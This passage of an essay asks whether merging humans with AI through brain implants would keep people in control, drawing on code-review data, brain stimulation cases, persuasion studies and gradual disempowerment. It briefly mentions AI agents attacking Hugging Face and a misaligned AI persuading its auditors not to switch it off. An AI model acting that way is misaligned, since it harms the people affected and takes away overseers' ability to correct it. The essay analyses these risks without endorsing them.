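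Experiments usually make a person look at every case, but at work people can stop looking when there is too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting.

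They reached the target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the total number was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to read. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, but approved twice as many changes without comment.

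This is close to what Yampolskiy meant by removing the human implicitly. The company still employed its reviewers, but it kept up with the extra work by letting more of it skip their review.

It isn't clear what the company lost. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. Perhaps human reviews hadn't been catching much, or reviewers were saving their attention for the changes that needed it. He and colleagues caution that their measures could miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so other companies may change more slowly.

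*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less clear pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with an especially low review rate, the rate dropped below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain their low rate.

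### Research that still needs people

AI may be able to take over most of the work of reviewing code. People seem harder to replace when nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

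The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the human authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems identified many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly added caveats to the papers and carried on. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

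So the agents had the criticism they needed but did not use it well. A human partner could have helped a great deal by telling them on the second day to start again. That message would have taken a few seconds and very few bits, which suggests that a person can contribute a lot through a slow link if their judgement is better than the AI's.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. A second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Their results show that in mid-2026 people could still contribute judgement that the agents lacked, but AI companies are trying to give agents that judgement too.

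OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work of AI agents inside the company. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

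These figures are OpenAI's own, and it used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. They describe the kind of interim period Licklider expected. OpenAI also predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. For now, that makes the researchers more valuable. If OpenAI succeeds in its plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, fewer tasks will need human researchers.

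None of these people has a brain implant, and it is hard to see how the faster connection from one would have helped. The reviewers had too much to read and understand, and the agents on the NeurIPS questions needed better judgement.

### Goals, legitimacy and a veto

A defender of merger can say that speed and accuracy are the wrong tests of whether people belong in a merged system. People could choose its goals, make its decisions legitimate, and veto the ones they can't accept.

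The claim that humans would still supply the goals is partly right. Only a patient can decide whether she would rather have one more year in good health or three in poor health. An AI might predict her choice, but the prediction is correct only if it matches what she wants, so her preference stays relevant however good the AI becomes. But it affects what the AI does only if someone has already aligned the AI to do what she wants.

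Humans might also still contribute legitimacy. A court might keep its human judges after an AI has become better at law, because citizens refuse to let a machine send them to prison. The judges would be useful for as long as the public insisted on them and the constitution required them. This could be a very long time, since some countries have kept monarchs for centuries after they stopped needing them to govern.

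A veto is harder to preserve, because using it well takes time and understanding. The Conversation suggests that the logical job for a human brain in defence is to check that decisions are ethical, but asks how this could work when the machine draws on more data than any brain can comprehend. A person who can't follow the reasoning can approve everything, reject everything or guess. The silent approvals at the software company may be an example of approving everything, though some reviewers had probably read the code and found nothing wrong.

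Competition makes it hard to keep a person meaningfully involved. In the speed model, a person who does just 1% of the work halves the system's speed compared with AI alone. A firm or army that keeps such a person will be under pressure to drop them if a rival already has, unless a law or treaty binds both. It could also keep the person's title but cut the time they have for each decision, leaving them a veto only on paper.

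But competition doesn't always keep companies from pausing AI work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, even though it had strong rivals. The pause was only partial, and when the company later restricted work on one powerful model, its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Still, people made these decisions, and the systems did stop.

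They did so without merging with anything. The patient can also tell her doctor what she wants without merging, and the judge might lose the public's trust by having a company's AI wired into their brain. Goals, legitimacy and vetoes are good reasons to keep humans in charge of AI, but they give little reason to merge. They might even be a reason not to merge, since people would have to be sure that a merged person's veto was still that person's own.

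### The test for obsolescence

Musk wanted brain links partly to keep people from becoming useless. Whether the links would do that depends on whether a person with an AI is more capable than the AI alone. Advocates of merger often leave out this comparison and instead compare a person who has an AI with a person who doesn't, where the first is nearly always more capable.

An implant may let a translator work ten times as fast and make fewer mistakes, but she is still obsolete if her clients can get equally good translations from the AI alone.

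The price of AI could delay the point at which people stop contributing. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest users were using more than $7,000 worth. While agents cost that much, a person who can do part of the work for less may keep the job. But an implant would reduce that cost advantage, since somebody would have to pay for the device and the surgery.

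In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, human-AI pairs did best where people were still better than the AI, which is where people are not yet in danger of becoming obsolete. Where the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. Merger could still postpone obsolescence in work where people and AI make different mistakes and people can learn which mistakes each tends to make. To prevent obsolescence permanently, the human part would have to keep improving along with the AI, and an ordinary brain with an implant has no obvious way to do that.

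## Who would steer a merged system

A person who contributed nothing to a merged system's work might still be in charge of it, just as a yacht owner who can't sail may still decide where the yacht goes because the crew follow her orders. Those who advocate merging as protection against AI need this to be true. Their critics suspect that coupling yourself to a far more capable system is one way to lose control, and Altman's remark that phones already tell us what to do suggests that this loss of control could start long before anyone has an implant.

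### Three tests of control

Chin and colleagues, who define control in terms of setting and achieving goals, also list what it requires. Whoever is in control must be able to change their goals as well as set them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, with enough power and speed to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. For a merged person, these requirements suggest three tests:

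1. The person can understand what the system is doing well enough to judge it.
2. The person can change the system's course.
3. The person has aims that the system didn't produce.

The yacht's owner could fail any one of these and pass the other two. She might be unable to read the charts, the crew might ignore her, or the captain might have spent years persuading her to want to go where he already planned to go.

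The third test is the hardest to state. If a system changed people's goals to match what it already intended to do, they would achieve every goal they set and might seem to be in perfect control. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that are already certain to be achieved, which rules out the crudest form of this manipulation. But a system could also nudge people towards goals that were merely convenient for it.

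We all get many of our aims from parents, friends and advertisers, so a reasonable version of the test is whether people could notice the influence, examine the reasons for the new aim and reject it. A student can do all this if a teacher argues for a career in medicine, but not if a drug makes the student adore medicine.

### What happens to patients with brain stimulators

The best evidence about long-term write access comes from deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send pulses into the brain, most often to treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch case in 2004 in which stimulation gave a 62-year-old man back much of his movement but made him manic, and drugs did not control the mania. When his doctors turned the stimulation down, the mania stopped but he was confined to bed. They asked him while he was free of mania which state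 he preferred, and he chose to keep the stimulator on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

The stimulator had changed what he wanted, so his wishes while it was running would have been a poor guide to whether it should keep running. His doctors could deal with this by turning it down and asking him again. This would be much harder with a person whose AI did most of their thinking, because with the AI off they might not understand the options.

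Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind the many claims that stimulation alters personality or agency. They concluded that much of the ethical debate rested on speculation, but they still took seriously the changes that some patients report. The cause of a change is also hard to identify, because Parkinson's disease and its drugs can affect behaviour too. The Dutch case shows that write access can alter a person's aims, but not how often this happens.

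An ordinary stimulator keeps to the settings a doctor has chosen. A closed-loop device reads brain activity and adjusts its own settings, making many small changes that nobody reviews. Gutoreva and colleagues point to brain-computer interfaces that detect a person's state and respond in real time to support attention. They take this as evidence that people and machines already regulate each other.

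Even an implant that doesn't stimulate the brain can affect someone's sense of control. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, in *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them of coming seizures. Some felt more confident and more in control, but the device could also cause severe distress and a feeling of lost control. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is.

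None of these devices had goals or could reason about its user, so when a stimulator changes someone's personality, the change is unintended. An unaligned AI with write access could make such changes on purpose, which was the worry raised earlier.

### Persuasion without an implant

An AI can also change people's minds by sending them text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

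The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

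| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the groups of humans. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

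The AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This should worry advocates of high-bandwidth links, who want more information to pass between people and AI. The debaters had a problem similar to Musk's slow thumbs, and the AI was so persuasive because it didn't. A faster link might not make an AI more persuasive, since people would still have to take in what it sent them, but it is unlikely to make them harder to persuade. A merged person would also be in contact with the AI all day for years, and nobody knows whether small shifts in opinion would add up over that time.

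People who changed their minds had not necessarily lost control. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, and someone who changes their view of a policy after learning a relevant fact has responded to a reason. If the fact is true, they may also understand their own aims better than before. But the AI argued for the side it was assigned, and few people could check in 14 minutes all the claims in replies that were each hundreds of words long. Someone who can't check the claims has to trust whoever gave the AI its instructions.

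Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors. A person might then still have an off switch, understand how it works and sincerely see no reason to press it.

### Reliance and lost skills

People who rely on an AI can also lose the ability to judge its work. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints without giving away the answers, and the rest without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group.

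Experts may be vulnerable too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall, but a decline of about a fifth is large enough to matter.

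A supporter of merger could say that none of this would trouble a merged person, because they would always have their AI. People who wear glasses don't worry that their unaided eyesight is poor. This is a good reply for most skills, since someone who has forgotten long division can still run a business with a calculator.

The reply doesn't work for the skill of checking the AI. People who can no longer tell good reasoning from bad can't rely on the AI to judge its own reasoning unless they already have grounds to trust it. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that people may lose the ability to audit the AI but keep the illusion of understanding, because it always offers an explanation. They blame this on delegation without clear boundaries, since people have often handed mental work to tools without becoming less capable overall.

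Heavy reliance also weakens the second test, because the option to stop an AI is of little use when stopping it would do too much harm. If a hospital's doctors can no longer read scans by themselves, the hospital can still switch off its AI, but patients would then go without diagnoses.

### How societies lose influence

A person who passed all three tests could still have very little say in what happened to the world. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because society stops needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly.

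Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of what it produces. Coffee is easy to buy because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it and customers have wages to spend on it. If AI does the work, most of the money stops going to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably, perhaps on dividends or a state income, but companies and AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

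Culture currently depends on people to create it and pass it on. AI can increasingly replace them as artists and even as companions, so culture may become less responsive to what is good for people. States would also have less reason to represent citizens whose taxes and work they no longer needed. Trouble in one area makes the others worse. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that had grown rich from AI could spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion.

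Who would steer a merged system depends largely on whether AI augments human workers or displaces them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technology either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. They expect AI to make those decisions too, which would leave displaced workers no more sophisticated jobs to move into.

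Merger is meant to augment people, but merged people would keep the influence that comes from being needed only if the human part still contributed something substantial. Workers' bargaining power comes from what they add to the result. Suppose a merged accountant produces £1,000 of work a day, and the same AI without her would produce £980. Her employer has no reason to pay more than £20 a day for her part. If she added £500, she could ask for a good wage and would be hard to ignore.

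Shares in AI companies, or laws that reserved certain decisions for people, could also preserve their influence, but unmerged people could have those too.

Merger could also make disempowerment harder to see. If AI replaced workers, wages would fall as a share of the economy, and the fall would appear in official statistics. Merged people would still earn wages, vote and shop. But if their AI had shaped what they wanted, their votes and purchases would not be much evidence of what they would have chosen without it.

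*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to combine steady human decline with uninterrupted progress in AI. But angry voters might interrupt that progress, or institutions might decay until they could no longer support the AI industry. Kulveit and colleagues had already pointed out that economic power can weaken political resistance, but it is hard to be confident that it always would.

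### The mitochondrion

Some people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI find encouragement in the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium that joined with another microbe. Neither partner can now survive without the other, and the arrangement has lasted more than a billion years.

Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that people and AI could join in a similar way. An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and inherits as a whole, so natural selection acts on it and not only on its parts. A honeybee colony is one, because colonies produce new colonies that resemble them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible future in which humans would provide reproduction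 and energy while AI served as the hub for information.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that makes everyone carry an AI device and copies the contents of parents' devices to their children's. Pairs of person and device would then have offspring pairs that resembled them, without anyone putting AI into human genes, and natural selection could favour some pairs over others. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group might alter what gets copied to bias people's behaviour towards its own goals.

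An experiment with bacteria shows how selection on groups can override competition among their members. Researchers grew red and green strains together in small wells, where green grew faster. When they chose at random which wells would seed the next round, green had taken over everywhere after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, both strains survived, even though green still grew faster.

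Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes by which humans and AI might become one individual:

1. AI that doesn't reproduce becomes a lasting part of society and changes which people do well.
2. AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, then form partnerships with humans.
3. AI passes from parents to children as part of how people develop.

Today's language models roughly fit the first route. That route alone would not create a new individual, because a combination of human and AI would count as one only if it reproduced and its offspring inherited its traits. The second and third routes could meet those conditions.

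Companies might merge with AI into units that evolve by natural selection sooner than families do. At present a firm doesn't have offspring in the evolutionary sense. But if an AI system held all of a firm's routines and knowledge, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff around it. Competition would then favour the kinds of firm that could be copied most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's routines.

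The mitochondrion is a less encouraging example because it lost most of its genes, and the nucleus, which descends from the other partner, now largely controls it. Rainey warns that humans could likewise end up essential but subordinate, and that having created AI "would confer no protection". Selection on the combination would favour whatever arrangement worked best, regardless of which part had made the other.

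Mitochondria have survived because cells need them, but they don't control the cell. Similarly, even if a merged system always needed its human half, that half might have no control over it. Evolution doesn't guarantee a partnership, either. Rainey also discusses contagious cancers in Tasmanian devils, which began as a devil's own cells and became a separate lineage that spreads from animal to animal.

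In the Max Planck Institute's account, Hochberg says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms. That is true, but unlike the bacterium, people have plans for their lives that they would have to give up, so a stable arrangement could still be bad for them.

The evolutionary account is a weak forecast. Natural selection on families with inherited AI would be slow, since ten human generations take around 250 years, and almost all estimates have superhuman AI arriving much sooner than that. Selection among companies could be much faster, but Rainey accepts that his analysis of humans and AI is speculative. Rainey and Hochberg also want people to steer the process. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary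 individual?* (2025), they recommend studying past transitions to combine cooperation with human agency.

### Designs that would keep people in charge

Other researchers think people could stay in control of a closely coupled system if its designers took enough care. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) distinguish tightly integrated human-AI hybrids by how much control the human keeps. In a regulated hybrid, the person can monitor the AI, interpret what it does and restrain it. In a dysregulated one, the coupling is just as tight, but the person can no longer correct mistakes, and the system amplifies them.

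A clever person could end up in either kind of system. Solé and colleagues think that loneliness, emotional trouble or attachment to a flattering chatbot could be enough to weaken someone's control. A user might share a delusion with a chatbot, be praised for it and return the next day with a more elaborate version.

Solé and colleagues also give the best argument for tight coupling, which is that it shortens the time between a mistake and its correction. A person who keeps control could then fix problems before they spread, much as a driver can correct a skid because the steering responds at once. This is an advantage in a regulated hybrid, but errors would spread just as quickly in a dysregulated one.

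Several proposals describe what regulation would involve. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) would judge a hybrid by whether the human learner keeps control of the thinking, regardless of the quality of the output. By this standard, a student and chatbot that produced a superb essay together would fail if the student had only approved it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an AI that is permanently connected to a person and may act without being asked, but only within limits the person has authorised. That would help with the second test, as long as the AI couldn't persuade the person to widen the limits whenever they prevented it from acting.

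Gutoreva and colleagues want the person and the AI to constrain each other. They object that an AI working through a long task can change how its human supervisor thinks before the supervisor intervenes. This is plausible, but it counts against their proposal too, since the AI could presumably change a partner's thinking in the same way. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework.

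Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, is more cautious about how far people and AI have joined. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a single, lasting set of memories and ideas with it, and says the last has not been established. Even if natural selection came to act on a person and an AI as one individual, they might still not think as one. Shi recommends keeping the AI's stored records separate from its reasoning and from the authority to act, and letting users accept, reject, reinterpret or delete its contributions.

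This advice addresses the third test, and it is practical for a chatbot or a headband. If an assistant's notes describe a user as bad with money, the user can read the notes and delete that line. The advice would be harder to apply to the third layer that Musk wants, where the AI's ideas would feel like the person's own. People can't reject a machine's suggestion without knowing that it came from the machine, or delete a belief the way they delete a file. A designer could label every thought that came from the AI, but then the AI would feel like a separate adviser again. Such safeguards therefore work best in the forms of coupling least like a merger.

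The Turkish experiment is good evidence that design matters, since the chatbot and the tutor ran on the same model. But people who want to finish their homework may prefer the chatbot. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put pressure on firms that insist on close human oversight. A careful design will protect most people only if they buy it or the law requires it.

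## Who would merge, who would refuse, and what unmerged AI would do

Suppose a woman's brain link works, she still contributes something to the merged system, and she stays in charge of it. She may have escaped domination by her own AI, but her merger does nothing about other AIs, and a takeover needs only one of them. Merging protects humanity only if merged people can deal with unmerged AI, and if people who don't merge are safe from both that AI and the merged people.

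### The AI that nobody merges with

Any AI good enough to be half of a merged person could probably also run without the person. The AI that an implant connects to runs on a company's computers, and the company can start another copy with no brain attached. A firm that sold a third layer of the mind to a million customers could use the same program to run factories or command drones. The exception would be artificial tissue that does nothing outside a brain, such as the brain-like additions that Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred.

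Altman argued in a 2017 post that the development of AI "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. By the same reasoning, somebody will eventually build superhuman AI and leave it unmerged. Merged people would then need either a lasting advantage over such AI or an agreement that limits it.

Merged people would find it hard to gain a lasting advantage, since a human-AI pair tends to fall behind AI alone once the AI is better at the work. They could try to compensate with numbers. In the earlier model of speed, a pair works 9.2 times as fast as an unaided person and the AI alone works 100 times as fast, so about 11 pairs could match one autonomous AI if the work divides neatly among them. Once AI is 1,000 times as fast as a person, matching it takes about 101 pairs. Merged people who controlled nearly all the world's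 computers might hold out for some time, but their share would have to keep growing.

Governments could instead agree to limit autonomous AI. If the limits worked, they would protect everyone from takeover, including people without implants, so the protection would not depend on merging.

Merger might still make an agreement easier to reach. A country that gave up autonomous AI would lose new medicines and weapons, and it might accept the loss more readily if merged researchers could supply some of them. But an exception for merged systems would be hard to police. If a treaty allowed powerful AI only with a human attached, a company could pay someone to wear a headset and approve whatever the AI proposed. To distinguish this from a real merger, inspectors would have to work out how much of each decision came from the person's brain. That would be more intrusive than checking what large data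 centres are doing, which is also difficult.

In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball objects that strict limits on AI would require "an unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion". He suspects that people will take the risk of going without such limits, at least for now, and he hopes for fusion with machines instead. His worry about surveillance is reasonable, but fusion doesn't remove the need to choose whether to limit AI. Unmerged AI can overtake people who have fused with machines unless strict limits prevent it, and those limits would bring the surveillance he fears.

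People could also combine a pause with merger by halting AI development until better brain links are ready. But after the pause, they would be safe only if merger let them match whatever AI developers built next, so they would still need a lasting advantage.

### Who would own the other half

In his 2018 interview with Axios, Musk said that Neuralink's long-term aim included "a sort of democratization of intelligence". He didn't want governments and large corporations to have a monopoly on intelligence in purely digital form. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) places Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in a faction that wants individuals to hold the power of AI. It contrasts this faction with one led by Anthropic, which it describes as favouring centralisation to keep that power from authoritarian rulers.

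Torres expects the opposite of what Musk promises: the "tech oligarchs", as Torres calls them, would never let the masses join them in the cloud, since they live in gated communities, build bunkers and want to flee to Mars. Torres also asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on.

Musk was talking about implants and Torres mainly about uploading, so both could be right. But the way billionaires live, which Torres cites, is weak evidence of what they would sell. The owners of phone companies may live behind gates too, and they have sold phones to billions of people because it was profitable. A company with a useful implant would have the same reason to find customers.

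The question of ownership is more troubling for Musk. An implant would give its user access to an AI, but the AI would most likely run in a data centre owned by a large corporation, the kind of owner he wanted to take power away from. The corporation could raise the price, replace the model or cut off a whole country. Erler and Müller point out that a company might design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company. They suggest certifying such advisers, as some countries certify financial ones, and requiring them to justify their recommendations. Musk's claim would be more convincing if people ran the AI on their own computers, though a home computer would be much less powerful than a data centre.

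Cost is another barrier. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Neuralink had told investors it expected each operation to cost about $10,500, including parts and labour, and planned to charge insurers about $40,000. Implants for eight billion people would cost $84 trillion at the lower figure, most of the world's economic output for a year, and $320 trillion at the higher one. Prices would presumably fall, as they did for phones, but the brain surgery would still take time. A million operations a year would be a hundred times Neuralink's reported target for 2030, but less than 1% of the number of babies born each year.

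Headbands could spread much faster because they need no surgeon. But they also carry less information, so the kinds of merger that could soon reach everyone are the least likely to help anyone keep up with AI. Even equal access would not guarantee equal benefits. Erler and Müller note that people differ in how well they can use a brain-computer interface, partly because the brain activity it reads varies from person to person, and training may not remove the gap.

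An essay in The Conversation argues that attempts to enhance humanity radically in anything like today's world would probably make inequality much worse. This prediction is based on present inequality rather than evidence about implants, and cheap phones are a partial counterexample. Unlike phones, however, implants can remain in customers' heads after the company that made them fails.

Makers of implants have done this, leaving some blind people with eye implants that nobody can repair. In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris (2022) investigated Second Sight, a Californian company whose retinal implant gave blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people had its devices. The company stopped making the implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the next year.

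Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to buy the device but eventually had to let surgeons remove it, as Jessica Hamzelou (2023) reported in *A brain implant changed her life. Then it was removed against her will*. Someone who relied on an implant for much of their memory and reasoning would lose far more, so the company that maintained it would have great power over them even if the company never failed.

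### Who says they would want an implant

The best American survey is now five years old. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults between 1 and 7 November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Pew recruited them by randomly sampling home addresses, so the sample should represent the country fairly well. Pew asked them about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. In Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 56% said widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society, 13% said it would be a good idea, and 31% were unsure. For themselves, 20% said they would want a chip and 78% said they would not.

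The same respondents were much keener on treatment, with 77% favouring implants to help paralysed people move and 64% favouring them to counter mental decline in old age. Only 25% favoured a chip that would let people search the internet by thought, the closest thing in the survey to a merger with AI, and 42% opposed it. Only 24% expected widespread use of chips for enhancement to improve people's decisions, which suggests the public may not see merger as a way to stay in control.

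More recent surveys have found similar reluctance, though they asked different questions. Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, reported a YouGov survey in 17 countries and territories in which 20% of respondents (25% of men and 15% of women) said they would consider having a chip in their brain if the technology became commercially available. Considering an implant is a weaker commitment than wanting one, so the match with Pew's 20% may be a coincidence.

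*Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports surveys of 1,000 Swiss internet users in 2023 and another 1,078 in 2025, which asked about implants, brain-computer interfaces and wearable devices together. The share who had never heard of these technologies fell from 75% to 67%, but the share with a strong intention to use them hardly changed, from 2.4% to 2.0%. The share who said they already used one rose from 5.1% to 8.9%, though some of them counted medical devices such as pacemakers. Frascaria and colleagues conclude that the technologies are reaching an early majority of the population, which seems too strong when two-thirds of respondents in 2025 had never heard of them.

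In Germany, people seemed more open to devices that need no surgery. For *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026), 1,142 people each read one of 12 descriptions of a futuristic wearable brain-computer interface. The device helped with sight, hand control or concentration, and would restore that ability, maintain it, improve it or extend it beyond the normal human range. Participants' average willingness to use the device was 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were less willing to use devices for concentration than for sight or hand control, and more willing to use devices that restored an ability than devices with any other purpose. Musk's third layer would be in the less popular group in both comparisons.

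Wehrle and colleagues attribute these differences to moral judgement, because participants also rated the less popular devices as less fair and less acceptable. But participants gave these moral ratings in the same survey as their preferences, so some may have called a device unfair because they already disliked it.

Surgery clearly puts some people off. In the UK, *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* found that most worries concerned the operations to implant and remove the devices. In Pew's survey, 53% said that chips for enhancement would be more acceptable if they didn't require surgery, and 59% said they would be more acceptable if their effects could be turned off.

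None of these questions presented an implant as protection against AI. Someone who doesn't want to process information faster might still accept surgery to avoid being ruled by a machine, if they believed it would work. The answers are better evidence about demand for enhancement than about what people would do if AI threatened them, but they suggest that a voluntary merger would begin with a minority.

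### Pressure on everyone else

Many people expect refusing to be difficult. In Pew's survey, 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. The Swiss respondents rated seven risks from 1 to 5, and social or institutional pressure to adopt the technology was the only one whose average rating did not fall between 2023 and 2025. It stayed at about 3.8, which moved it from fifth place to third. Frascaria and colleagues note that Zuckerberg has already suggested people without AI glasses may be at a disadvantage in the future.

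Soldiers could face the most direct pressure because they have to follow orders. Erler and Müller think civilians are unlikely to face much pressure to get invasive implants in the foreseeable future, but that employers might require headsets that monitor attention. Some Chinese schools have already tried such headbands on pupils. Erler and Müller worry about privacy and unreliable readings, but they don't think requiring a headset is necessarily wrong, since employers also require training.

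Competition could push people to merge almost as strongly as an order would. Suppose half the lawyers in a city get implants that let them draft a contract in an hour instead of a day. The others lose clients until they get implants too. Fees then fall and the first group loses its advantage, though every lawyer has now had brain surgery. Even a lawyer who wished nobody had merged would have had good reason to get an implant, so high uptake would not show that people approved of merging.

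If people merged for protection against AI, governments could also pressure them to do so. If the plan needed nearly everyone to take part, each refusal would put others at risk, and officials might treat it as they sometimes treat refusing a vaccine in an epidemic. But compulsory brain surgery would itself be a severe form of domination. A plan that needed only volunteers would avoid this, but everyone else would depend on them for safety. In the United States, the volunteers might be the 20% who told Pew they wanted a chip.

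### Being ruled by merged humans

Domination by merged humans could be better or worse than domination by AI, depending on which humans and which AI. Almost any human ruler would be better than an AI that killed everyone. Merged people would start with human attachments, and many would have parents or friends who had refused to merge. They would also remember being ordinary humans. This fits Chalmers's view that the flaws of enhanced humans would at least be familiar.

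Human flaws can be terrible even when they are familiar. People take revenge and enjoy humiliating their rivals, and a machine need not do either. An AI that cared about people might govern them better than most human rulers have.

Merged rulers would also escape some of the limits on earlier tyrants, who needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes, and who eventually died. Rulers with enough AI could do without the soldiers and workers, and uploaded rulers might not die of old age. If their AI had shaped the rulers' aims, the people they ruled could be living under AI domination without knowing it.

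So rule by merged humans would probably be better than rule by a hostile AI, but that is a weak reason to create such rulers while other choices remain. One such choice is to delay advanced AI. Respondents to Buterin's polls preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by one group.

### What the rules cover

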